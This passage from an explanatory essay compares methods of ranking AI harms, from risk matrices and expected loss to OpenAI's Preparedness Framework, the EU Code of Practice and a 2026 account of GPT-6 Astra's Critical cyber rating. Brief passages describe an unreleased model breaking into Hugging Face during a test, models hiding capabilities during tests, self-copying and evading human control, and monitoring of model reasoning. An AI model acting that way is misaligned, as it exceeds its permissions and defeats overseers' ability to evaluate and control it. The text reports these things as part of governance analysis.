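Cox also worked out what a matrix needs to agree at least roughly with a ranking by expected loss. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the result for project managers. A red cell can't share an edge with a green cell if every red risk is to have a larger expected loss than every green one. Otherwise, a risk on the green side near one end of the edge could have a larger expected loss than a risk on the red side near the other end. A matrix with only these two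 colours can't meet this condition, because a red cell will always border a green one somewhere.

Talbot (2018), a practitioner who defends risk matrices, accepts that they can mislead people who are inexperienced or have an agenda. He values them because they keep a workshop on track and show a lot of information at a glance. This helps when a team has an afternoon to sort 50 risks and find the ten that need proper estimates.

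In the UK's matrix, each step up in likelihood or deaths is roughly a factor of five, so adding the two scores ranks risks roughly by expected deaths. Multiplying the scores, as many people do, gives the wrong order. For example, a 0.1% chance of 2,000 deaths scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for deaths, while a 2% chance of 100 deaths scores 3 for each. Both risks come to two expected deaths and both pairs of scores add up to 6, but the products are 5 and 9. Adding is less accurate for financial costs, because each step in cost is a factor of ten while each step in likelihood is about a factor of five.

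### Ranking by expected loss

Ranking harms by expected loss avoids the problems with the cells of a risk matrix. In an invented example, AI adds a 2% yearly chance of a cyber disaster that would cost $200 billion, and it also adds $6 billion a year in fraud. The expected loss from the disaster is 2% of $200 billion, or $4 billion a year, so fraud ranks first. If the chance is 3%, the two are equal, and at 4% the disaster ranks first with $8 billion.

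No current test can tell a 2% yearly chance of disaster from a 3% one. AISI's cyber ranges measure whether a model can complete an attack, not how often someone will carry out a disastrous one. Waiting wouldn't help much either, because 20 years without a disaster would be only weak evidence for the lower figure. The chance of getting through 20 years without one is 67% if the yearly chance is 2%, and 54% if it is 3%.

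Risk models such as SaferAI's don't help here, since they mostly cover familiar kinds of attack. The fraud figure is also uncertain. Estimates of AI-related fraud in the US range from about $3 billion to $25 billion a year, so the disaster would need a yearly chance of between 1.5% and 12.5% to rank equal with fraud.

This break-even probability is more useful than the order. An expert who can't choose between 2% and 3% may still be confident that the chance is below 12.5%, or above 1%. If the expert's whole range lies on one side of the break-even probability, the order is settled. Otherwise, the expert at least knows which number to investigate.

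Ranking by expected loss also gives equal weight to a guaranteed loss of $4 billion and a 2% chance of losing $200 billion, and it requires putting a dollar value on every injury. Anyone who objects to either feature can use a method with several criteria instead.

### Scoring, weighting and adding

Multi-criteria analysis keeps different kinds of harm separate until the last step. In a well-known example, *Drug harms in the UK* (2010) by Nutt, King and Phillips ranked 20 drugs on 16 criteria, nine for harm to users and seven for harm to others. A group of experts scored every drug in a one-day workshop.

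On each criterion, the most harmful drug got 100 points and a harmless one would get 0. A drug with 50 points was supposed to be half as harmful as the one with 100. Scoring this way is harder than ranking the drugs, but it makes the later arithmetic meaningful.

The experts then weighted the criteria by comparing the "swing" from 0 to 100 on each, asking how big the difference in harm was and how much they cared about it. Deaths related to drug use, such as those from car crashes and lung cancer, got a weight of 100 within their group, and deaths from the drug's own toxicity got 80. Because the weight depends on the size of the swing as well as the kind of harm, a criterion on which the worst drug does little damage should get a low weight even if everyone considers that kind of damage terrible.

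After the experts had compared the groups with each other, the team rescaled the weights to add up to 100. Economic cost got the highest, at 12.8, followed by injury to others at 11.5 and crime at 10.2. All the harms to users together got 46, and harms to others got 54. A drug's total is the sum of each score multiplied by its weight:

total = (w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + … + w₁₆ × s₁₆) ÷ 100

Alcohol came first with 72, ahead of heroin with 55 and crack cocaine with 54. The totals had almost no correlation with the drugs' legal classes (0.04).

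Nutt and colleagues tested how far the weights would have to change before alcohol lost first place. Crack would overtake it only if the weight on harm to users rose from 46 to nearly 70. In their published results, on a scale of 0 to 100, crack leads alcohol by about 24 points in harm to users and alcohol leads crack by about 54 in harm to others, so the two tie when the weight on harm to users is 54 ÷ (54 + 24), or 69%. For heroin to take first place, the weight on one of the two criteria for deaths would have to rise by more than 15 points.

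### The dispute over the drug ranking

Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson objected in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness* (2011) that such weights are value judgements, which the public can't simply delegate to scientists. A committee's values may differ from voters', however good its evidence. Nutt and colleagues agree that no objective data can confirm the weights, but their tests show that someone with moderately different values would still put alcohol first.

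Another objection is that the committee mostly scored harm to users per person, but harm to others across the whole country. Changing the weights doesn't fix this, because the per-person scores leave out how many people are harmed. Tobacco therefore scored 26 points and the drug GHB 19, although the UK had about 8.5 million smokers and only about 50,000 GHB users.

Adding scores also fails when harms make each other worse. Caulkins and colleagues point out that an addictive substance is no problem if it is harmless, and a poison is little problem if nobody wants to take it. The danger comes from the combination, which a sum of separate scores can miss. Emotional dependence on a chatbot could likewise matter much more if the chatbot gives dangerous advice.

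They also argue that a government chooses between policies, not between drugs. Even if alcohol is the most harmful drug, banning it might do more harm than it prevents. They recommend replacing totals with a table that has a column for each kind of harm and separate rows for the same drug under different policies. A table for AI would have one row for fraud under present rules and another for fraud if banks had to delay large transfers.

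Replying to the same critics about an earlier version of the ranking, Nutt said it was imperfect but "good enough to be useful", as quoted by Medical Xpress (2011). He added that politicians already reduce each drug's harms to one point on a scale when they choose its legal class. This is a fair defence of total scores, because a reader of the table still has to weigh its columns somehow, but it doesn't justify mixing harm per person with total harm.

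Later teams have repeated the exercise. In *European rating of drug harms*, van Amsterdam, Nutt and colleagues had 40 experts score 20 drugs. Alcohol scored 72, heroin 55 and crack 50, almost the same as in the British study. In the American study *US drug policy does not align with experts' rankings of drug harms* (2026), Broman and colleagues had experts consider the number of people harmed as well as the harm to each. Fentanyl came first with 90, followed by methamphetamine, crack and heroin. The agreement between the British and European results is weaker evidence than it seems, because Nutt and Phillips worked on both studies and the criteria were similar. The American study differed in country, drugs and scoring, so we can't tell which of these lowered alcohol's rank.

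### Hacking and consumer harm with two sets of weights

The same steps work for AI harms. All the scores and weights in this example are invented:

| Criterion | Cyberattacks | Consumer harms | Emergency planner's weight | Consumer agency's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money lost in a normal year | 40 | 100 | 20 | 40 |
| Psychological injury in a normal year | 10 | 100 | 20 | 40 |
| Damage in the worst plausible year | 100 | 20 | 60 | 20 |

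With the planner's weights, cyberattacks get 8 + 2 + 60 = 70 points and consumer harms get 20 + 20 + 12 = 52. With the agency's weights, cyberattacks get 16 + 4 + 20 = 40 and consumer harms get 40 + 40 + 4 = 84. The planner and the agency rank the two harms in opposite orders even though they agree on every score.

If the two criteria for a normal year keep equal weights, the order changes when the worst year's weight passes about 48%. Deciding whether the worst year matters that much is easier than deciding which harm is worse overall.

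But the table doesn't show how likely the worst year is. Nutt and colleagues could leave likelihood out because they were scoring drugs that people already used. For a cyber disaster that hasn't happened, the planner's weight of 60 may reflect a belief that it is likely, that it would be terrible, or both. Using a disaster's expected damage instead of the worst year would separate factual estimates from value judgments, but it would bring back the problem of telling a 2% chance from a 3% chance.

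### Do rare disasters deserve extra weight?

Some people would put the $200 billion disaster first even at a 2% likelihood. One reason is that a loss is worse than its size suggests if it leaves someone unable to recover. A hospital group with $100 million in reserves can survive losing $4 million a year to fraud if its income covers the loss. A 2% yearly chance of losing $200 million has the same expected loss, but a loss that large could force the group to close its hospitals.

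This is a good argument for the hospital group but a weaker one for a whole country. For the US, $200 billion is about 0.6% of annual GDP, so the country could recover. A disaster of that size might still overwhelm repair firms and emergency rooms because so much would fail at once. Those effects belong in the estimate of the loss, and giving the disaster extra weight for them as well would count them twice.

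One way to give large losses extra weight is to raise each loss to a power slightly above 1 before multiplying by its probability. With losses in billions and a power of 1.2, the disaster scores 0.02 × 200^1.2, or about 11.5, and fraud scores 6^1.2, or about 8.6. The disaster now ranks above fraud, as it would with any power above about 1.12, so a small extra weight on large losses is enough to reverse the order. The fraud score assumes that a year of fraud is one loss of $6 billion. If it were treated as millions of small losses, it would score far less.

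Irreversibility is another reason to give some harms extra weight. A bank can refund stolen money, but nobody can bring back the dead or, perhaps, restore a democracy that has collapsed. Whether a harm can be reversed depends more on its kind than on its size. A suicide after a chatbot conversation is as irreversible as a death in a hospital blackout, while a company can eventually replace most of the computers it loses in an attack. Irreversibility therefore supports extra weight for all deaths and for disasters that would prevent a society from recovering, but not for every cyberattack.

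The unreliability of small probabilities can support ranking the disaster higher as well as lower. Suppose an analyst thinks the yearly chance of the disaster is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. The average is about 5%, which makes the expected loss about $10 billion and puts the disaster above fraud. Uncertainty therefore doesn't justify treating the chance as zero or using only the lower figure.

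With extreme outcomes, though, the same arithmetic can give a guess far too much influence over the order. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing all 8 billion people means 8,000 expected deaths a year. At the US health department's $14.1 million per death, that is about $113 billion, far more than the fraud. If the chance is one in a billion, it is only $113 million. Nobody has evidence that could show which probability is closer to the truth. It seems reasonable to require some account of how such a disaster would happen before letting it decide the order, and to give more weight to an account whose steps have partly been tested.

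### Can many small losses outweigh a few deaths?

Ranking fraud above a deadly cyberattack assumes that many small losses can add up to something worse than a few deaths. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon rejected this kind of adding in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In his example, a man trapped in a television station's transmitter room is suffering painful electric shocks during a World Cup match, and rescuing him right away would interrupt the broadcast. Scanlon thinks the man should be rescued right away, no matter how many viewers would miss part of the match.

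Alastair Norcross argued in *Comparing Harms* (1997) that ordinary policy already accepts some deaths in exchange for small benefits to many people. A lower speed limit would save lives, but most people prefer to get home sooner. The value of a statistical life rests on a similar trade between money and the risk of death.

A middle position is to count smaller harms against deaths only if they are serious for the people who suffer them. Losing a retirement fund would count, but losing $20 would not. If $2 billion of the $6 billion in fraud were small losses, only $4 billion would count, and fraud would tie with the cyber disaster at 2%.

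The same rule has to apply to the disaster. If its $200 billion cost were spread evenly over about 330 million Americans, each would lose about $600, and much of the total might not count either. Refusing to add up small losses therefore gives more weight to deaths and ruined lives, whether they happen in one event or in thousands, so it doesn't automatically rank catastrophes higher.

### People with little protection

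The same financial loss can harm people to very different degrees. A $2,000 scam may leave one victim unable to pay the rent, while another only has to cancel a holiday. Counting the first case as worse requires a better measure of harm than dollars, but not a special theory of fairness.

Some also argue that harm to people who are badly off or can't protect themselves should count for more, even when the harm is equal. Children are the clearest case, because they can't judge a chatbot's advice as well as adults can and didn't choose the safeguards. Suppose $2 billion of the $6 billion in fraud falls on people with almost no savings, and a government counts those losses three times. Fraud then scores $10 billion, and the disaster would need a 5% yearly chance to match it.

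That comparison is unfair if the weight applies only to fraud. A cyberattack on hospitals would also hurt people who depend on others for protection, and patients on ventilators have even less control than a retired person answering a phone call. The government would have to estimate who would suffer in both cases. The UK collects information on how each emergency would affect vulnerable people, but records it separately from the seven dimensions it scores.

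The main objection to fairness weights is that analysts can easily adjust them to put the harm they want first. Publishing the ranking with and without the weights makes this harder. Leaving the weights out is also a value judgment, because it counts every dollar lost equally, no matter who loses it.

### Catastrophe first or present harms first

The best case for putting catastrophe first has four steps:

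1. Some disasters would do damage that no later effort could repair.
2. AI makes such disasters likely enough to matter.
3. Waiting for records would mean waiting for the first disaster.
4. Courts, banks and consumer agencies already deal with many present harms, so more work on disasters would achieve more.

The philosopher Toby Ord makes a broader argument of this kind about human extinction in *The Precipice* (2020). In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. OpenAI justified its high threshold for "severe harm" in a similar way.

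The best case for putting present harms first starts from what people already know:

1. These harms are happening, and many of the victims can't protect themselves.
2. A government can try a measure against them, see whether it works and correct it.
3. Estimates of catastrophe are so uncertain that they could justify almost any priority.

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two of their co-authors took this side in March 2023, in response to an open letter asking for a pause in training powerful models. They wanted regulators to focus on what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and producing large amounts of synthetic media, rather than on imagined future minds.

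People who put catastrophe first reply that a harm isn't larger just because it is easier to count. Their opponents answer that the uncounted harms may still be small, and that AI companies benefit when regulators overlook their current products. That incentive is a reason to check the companies' estimates, but it doesn't show they are wrong, and many researchers without it also worry about catastrophe.

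The fourth step in the case for catastrophe is the weakest. Agencies exist to deal with fraud, but the lawsuits over chatbots suggest that protection against psychological harm is far less settled. The third step in the case for present harms is also weaker than it seems. It is convincing when the probability is a one-in-a-million guess, but much less so for an attack on a hospital network, where models have already completed many of the technical steps in simulations. For a $200 billion cyber disaster, both sides could probably agree to compare expected losses and argue about the probability. They couldn't do this for human extinction, because the ranking would depend as much on their values as on the probability.

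### Reporting an uncertain order

A ranking can show its uncertainty by giving each harm a range of places. In this invented example, an analyst gives each harm a range of expected yearly losses and treats every value in the range as equally likely. A computer draws one value for each harm, ranks the three and repeats this many times:

| Harm | Expected yearly loss | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
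| Fraud | $4 billion to $8 billion | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Hacking | $2 billion to $8 billion | 33% | 63% | 4% |
| Harmful chatbot conversations | $1 billion to $3 billion | 0% | 4% | 96% |

A plain list would put fraud first, hacking second and chatbot conversations third. The table shows that third place is fairly secure but first place isn't. The percentages depend on the accuracy of the ranges and assume that the three losses vary independently. If better AI models made both fraud and hacking worse, the computer should draw high values for them together.

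Tiers are simpler to read. The analyst could put two harms in the same tier unless one ranks above the other in at least 90% of the draws. Fraud and hacking would share the top tier, and chatbot conversations would be in the next one. With more harms, A may be too close to B to separate, and B too close to C, while A is clearly above C. The analyst then has to put two close harms in different tiers or let the tiers overlap.

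A single position on a risk matrix can leave out a wide range of estimates. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the UK's 2026 register gives a large digital outage a likelihood anywhere from 1% to over 25% and an impact from moderate to catastrophic. That range covers nine of the matrix's 25 cells, but the summary matrix shows the outage in only one. The register's individual entries use lines to show the uncertainty around each point.

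When a ranking depends on values, the most useful addition is the weight at which the order changes, such as the 69% for crack and alcohol or the 48% for the worst year of cyberattacks. Readers can accept the order if their own weight is far from that point, but should treat the two harms as tied if it is close. This test varies only the weights, so an analyst should also drop each criterion in turn and rescore the harms by total damage instead of damage per person.

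## The criteria developers and regulators use to choose priorities

Most developers and regulators set a threshold for harms instead of publishing a ranking. A harm above the threshold triggers special duties, such as testing every major new model for it before release. A company that has separate tests and safeguards for hacking and for biological weapons doesn't need to decide which is worse, or how much stolen money is as bad as a death. But it must still decide which harms go above the threshold, and a harm just below it can get far less attention than one just above.

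### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has an explicit test for this. Since April 2025, OpenAI has tracked a capability only if it creates a risk that meets all five of these criteria:

1. Plausible: there is an identifiable chain of causes from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI has tests, or can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: a plausible scenario would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
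4. Net new: without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the same outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could remedy it.

The list contains three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up the research that produces better AI). A risk has to meet every criterion, so one that could kill a million people is left off if nobody can test for it. In the weighted scores for drugs, by contrast, a very high score on one criterion could make up for a low score on another.

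Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that OpenAI doesn't explain why the categories it excluded fail the criteria. Applying the criteria to hacking and two consumer harms gives roughly these results:

| Criterion | Hacking | Fraud | Harmful chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Pass | Pass, as a total over many scams | Unclear, because causes are disputed |
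| Measurable | Pass | Not yet, but tests are possible | Partly |
| Severe | Pass | Only if losses add up over years | Only if deaths add up over years |
| Net new | Pass | Depends on the description | Depends on the description |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Pass | Mostly fail | Deaths pass, slow harms mostly fail |

### Plausible and severe

Hacking meets the first and third criteria fairly easily. An attack on many hospitals at once could kill thousands of people, and models have already completed many of the technical steps on simulated networks.

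Fraud also has an obvious path from capability to harm, since a cloned voice helps a scammer take someone's money. But each scam is small, so fraud becomes severe only when the losses are added up. OpenAI's definition of severe harm doesn't specify a period or require the harm to come from a single incident. At $25 billion a year, the high estimate for AI-related fraud in the US, losses would take eight years to reach $200 billion.

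The same question arises for chatbot conversations. If they contributed to a hypothetical ten deaths a week, the total would pass 2,000 in under four years. That would be "thousands" of deaths, although no single week would look like a catastrophe and lawyers would dispute the cause of each death.

### Measurable

Hacking ranks highest on this criterion because it has much better tests than fraud or harmful chatbot conversations. The criterion favours harms that already have tests, which may be those researchers found easiest or most interesting to study.

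Developers can exclude a very severe harm from their priorities when it is hard to test for. OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear and radiological capabilities in 2025, partly because nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. It also cited physical obstacles, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material.

The criterion has good reason behind it, because a rule that says to stop when a model reaches a certain level is useless if nobody can tell whether it has. OpenAI has a second list, its "research categories", for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria. Nuclear and radiological capabilities moved there, along with four others, including a model's ability to copy itself and its ability to hide what it can do during a test. OpenAI promises to develop better threat models and tests for them.

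But neither fraud nor psychological injury is on the second list. Both lack tests partly because little effort has gone into creating any. If a company funds new tests mainly for harms it already considers important, other harms will keep failing this criterion.

### Net new

Whether a harm is new depends on how someone describes it. Scammers were emptying bank accounts by phone long before 2021, the year OpenAI gives as an example baseline. But suppose one person with a voice model can now make 50,000 personalised calls a day for $5,000, which in 2021 would have taken 1,000 callers making 50 calls each. Because OpenAI counts scale and cost, one person doing the work of 1,000 scammers is net new, even though a pensioner losing $2,000 is not.

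Whether the harms of chatbots count as new also depends on how they are described. People gave each other dangerous advice before 2021, but no product held long, private conversations with hundreds of millions of people every week. The same is true even of hacking. The best state hackers could already break into well-defended networks, but now someone with much less skill or money might do it.

A fixed baseline avoids the moving-baseline problem, but it becomes less realistic every year because criminals now have AI tools that nobody had in 2021. Compared with a 2021 baseline, a new model could look dangerous even if it added nothing to what last year's models can do.

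OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) collected reactions to this clause. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". OpenAI's conditions partly address this criticism. However, staying more protective than a company with almost no safeguards is a low bar, so how much the conditions restrain OpenAI depends almost entirely on its own judgement about overall risk.

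### Instantaneous or irremediable

A harm qualifies if people feel it at once or if nobody can reverse it. A blackout meets the first criterion even if engineers restore the power the next day, and a death meets the second. Most fraud fits less well, since losses build up over months and banks can sometimes refund them. A chatbot that gradually leaves its users more isolated would probably meet neither criterion, at least at first.

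The argument for setting slow harms aside is that they leave time to respond. A developer can release a product, watch what happens and correct it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from outside the company, applies similar reasoning to hacking, arguing that small-scale misuse will probably happen, and be noticed, before large-scale misuse, and that a developer can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers. If so, some of the harm from hacking is also easier to limit than the criterion suggests. This reasoning applies less well to an attack that does all its damage in one night, or to a model that people can download.

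Having time to correct a slow harm also helps only if someone keeps measuring it, and OpenAI's May update on distressed ChatGPT users gave no new estimates. Without regular measurements, the harm can grow for years before anyone knows whether it needs correcting. By then it may be hard to undo, for instance because people have given up friendships or skills that take a long time to rebuild.

### Persuasion leaves the list

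When critics complain that OpenAI's list of tracked harms leaves some out, the company mainly replies that its other policies cover lesser harms. In late 2026, its safety news page, *Safety*, listed posts about protections for teenagers and violence prevention alongside posts about hacking, so a harm can evidently receive staff and money without being on the tracked list.

In its framework, OpenAI commits to holding back a model rated High in a tracked category until the safeguards are good enough, but it makes no such commitment for other harms, however many people they affect.

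OpenAI changed how it handles persuasion when it stopped tracking it as a risk in April 2025. It had tracked persuasion because a model that was very good at changing people's minds might help someone swing an election. Goldman and Kahn report that OpenAI would no longer assess models for this risk before release. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would instead address it through the Model Spec (which sets out how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

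OpenAI gave two main reasons for excluding persuasion. It said that persuasion didn't meet the criteria for inclusion, which require a specific level of severe harm, and that many of the problems needed solutions across society, such as labels showing where a picture or video came from. The company supported state bills on such labels in Florida and California.

Critics thought this decision underestimated the danger of persuasion. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research organisations, told Goldman and Kahn that it ignored context, because persuasion could be especially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, called it a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried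 more broadly that companies might give a risk lower priority just as their models were getting closer to posing it.

A safety researcher outside OpenAI, who asked Goldman and Kahn not to name him, defended the change, arguing that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than hacking or weapons. For example, researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with a chatbot could get people to question conspiracy theories, but the same skill could be used to spread them.

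Having both helpful and harmful uses is a weak reason for OpenAI to stop tracking persuasion, because hacking has both too. OpenAI wants defenders to use its models to find and fix flaws, and still tracks what attackers could do with them. A better reason is that the harm from persuasion is hard to test. An experiment can show how many people a model persuades, but the damage from a political campaign also depends on who runs it, how many voters it reaches and how close the election is. Monitoring how people use the model may reveal more about this than testing before release. But OpenAI could have committed to keep developing tests by making persuasion a research category, as it did with nuclear weapons.

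### The EU's four systemic risks

The EU's AI Act gives developers of the most capable general-purpose models extra duties to deal with systemic risks. It defines these as risks that are specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact can come from a model's reach or from its effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

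A developer can show that it complies by signing the EU's Code of Practice. The Code specifies four systemic risks that signatories have to assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control over a model
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

The fourth's place was not always certain. Goldman and Kahn noted that when OpenAI dropped persuasion, some Members of the European Parliament were complaining that a draft of the Code had made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary.

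Signatories also have to look for systemic risks that aren't on the list. The Code describes characteristics that count towards including a risk, such as how many people it reaches, how quickly it takes effect and how hard it is to reverse. Unlike OpenAI's five criteria, these don't all have to apply, so a slow harm that affects 50 million people could qualify on reach alone if it also meets the Act's definition.

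Consumer harms are therefore more likely to qualify under the Code, but they don't qualify automatically. Harmful chatbot conversations could affect public health, and they reach a huge number of people. A developer could still argue that the risk isn't specific to the most advanced capabilities, because people also became attached to much simpler chatbots. The same argument could apply to fraud, since a scammer may need only a cheap voice-cloning tool.

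OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 covers only the Code's four risks. Persuasion, or at least the part of it that falls under harmful manipulation, was therefore back on one of OpenAI's lists about a year after the company removed it from the other. OpenAI describes manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour. Its examples include influence operations and election interference, but don't mention a chatbot that encourages one lonely user to depend on it.

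Manipulation has returned, but OpenAI still treats it differently from the other three risks. For those three, it estimates the severity and probability of harm and sorts capabilities into three tiers. For manipulation, it has published no tiers and calls its approach "exploratory". As in 2025, it believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The law has made OpenAI address manipulation in public, but the company has not published a level of manipulative ability at which it would hold back a model.

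Keeping two lists is not necessarily inconsistent. When it introduced the newer framework, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and a company can reasonably have stricter priorities than the law does. But the two lists show that the five criteria reflect OpenAI's choice, and that a regulator looking at the same models set different priorities.

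### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Other developers have chosen different priorities. Most of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues studied monitored two to four kinds of risk, usually chosen from hacking, weapons, manipulation and loss of control.

Google DeepMind had the widest coverage and, according to Stelling and colleagues, was the only company to cover all of hacking, weapons, harmful manipulation and AI research done by AI. It also considered whether a model could use its reasoning to get around human control. But it described its thresholds as levels with a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase, so its broad coverage didn't make its priorities much clearer.

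Anthropic's May 2025 policy set formal thresholds for weapons and for AI that automates AI research. It listed hacking for further investigation but set no threshold for it. Anthropic replaced this version in February 2026. According to Stelling and colleagues, only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 gave more than a minimal explanation of why they excluded certain risks.

OpenAI partly based its five criteria on Meta's framework, and Stelling and colleagues describe the two companies' criteria as the same. Yet Meta named "scaled long-form fraud and scams" that cause widespread economic damage among the catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent. Similar criteria can evidently lead a company to include or exclude fraud, depending on whether it considers the harm from a single scam or from a very large number of them.

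Meta's inclusion of fraud may have had little practical effect, because its commitment to stop development applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and scammers can usually use other tools. None of the three companies had a separate category for harmful chatbot conversations.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

Once OpenAI tracks a capability, it rates models at two levels. A High rating means the model could significantly increase existing ways of causing severe harm. In hacking, this includes automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before it releases a model rated High.

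OpenAI uses its Critical rating for dangers with no ready precedent. A model meets the threshold for hacking if, without human help at each step, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Safeguards must then be in place during development as well, and OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified what they should be.

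*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. About 16 months after OpenAI published the thresholds, GPT-6 Astra reached the higher one:

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| February | Released the first model that it treated as High for hacking |
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical |
| 18 August | Announced that it had paused some training for two weeks |
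| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had held back |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |

OpenAI based its first August decision on a few days of internal tests and the opinions of experts. It made the decision the night before the announcement, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company then paused any work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements and began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions wherever it worked as an agent.

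"Cannot rule out" reverses the usual burden of proof. OpenAI acted because nobody could show that the model lacked a capability, rather than waiting for proof that the model had it. This rule is sensible when failing a test is only weak evidence that a model lacks the capability, and when a mistake could do serious harm. It wouldn't work for every harm. Nobody can rule out that a chatbot contributes to some deaths, so a company that applied the rule there would always have to act.

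By September OpenAI had more evidence, the most important probably being the expert-led assessment of Astra's attacks on a hardened browser and operating system. OpenAI hasn't defined "many" or "hardened" precisely enough to settle whether two such systems amount to "many hardened real-world critical systems". Its apparent disagreement with Irregular can't be settled for the same reason, but overrating a dangerous model is safer than underrating it.

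### What the rating changed

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety for the first time. It's hard to tell how much the rating contributed, because OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down, the rating and an incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test.

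OpenAI now monitors its most capable models during any training or evaluation that involves tools. The monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the models themselves use. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.

The Critical rating also affected customers, delaying and restricting Astra's release without preventing it. OpenAI at first offered the model's most advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them through a programme for defenders. It warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to security. No estimate of the number of distressed ChatGPT users could have triggered the same process, because the framework has no tiers for that harm.

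OpenAI continued smaller-scale training of Astra under stricter controls rather than stopping all development. This kept its promise if the promise was to halt only until it had decided which safeguards were needed. But a company that writes those requirements after reaching the threshold can end the halt whenever it is satisfied with them. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it rated Astra Critical and approved its release under the old version.

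OpenAI still hadn't published a replacement for the framework by early December 2026, so the five criteria remain its published test for what to track. In August it said it would "evolve" the framework, but the changes it announced then were mostly about how it trains and monitors models, rather than which harms it considers. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) asked whether the next version would make the emergency safeguards permanent. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described early guidelines for structured arguments that a training run is safe, and said the company was working on a framework to codify them.

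### Companies judging their own models

At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders reviews test results and recommends what to do. Senior management decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. All of them work for or govern a company that earns money by releasing models.

The company also decides which models the framework covers. Goldman and Kahn report that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report the day before their article appeared, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Outsiders may also struggle to find out who does the assessing. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained.

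Self-assessment can also go wrong when the developer acts in good faith. Constantin reports that OpenAI left the model that broke into Hugging Face unmonitored because it had underestimated what the model could do. An outside assessor might have made the same mistake, but would not have had an incentive to keep training on schedule.

The Astra rating is the best evidence on the other side, because OpenAI gave its own model the most serious rating available and accepted delays, extra costs and restrictions on what it could sell. Outside testers such as AISI and Irregular also make it harder for a company to understate a model's hacking ability. But this check works best where outsiders have good tests. For chatbot conversations, OpenAI holds most of the data, and nobody else can easily repeat its estimates.

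The law is beginning to make these promises binding. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, although it isn't clear what would count as a violation. Signatories to the EU's Code must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Penalizing companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less.

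### How the frameworks scored

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues published scores for the frameworks of twelve companies. The study came from SaferAI, which also produced the risk models for hacking. The researchers scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process.

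The median company scored 18%. A company that copied the best practice found anywhere among the twelve would have scored 54%, so much of the gap was within reach. These are some of the results, with an average of the two areas that matter most for choosing priorities:

| Company | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Average of those two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 23.5% |
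| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 30% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 18% | 17.5% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 21.5% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 21.5% |

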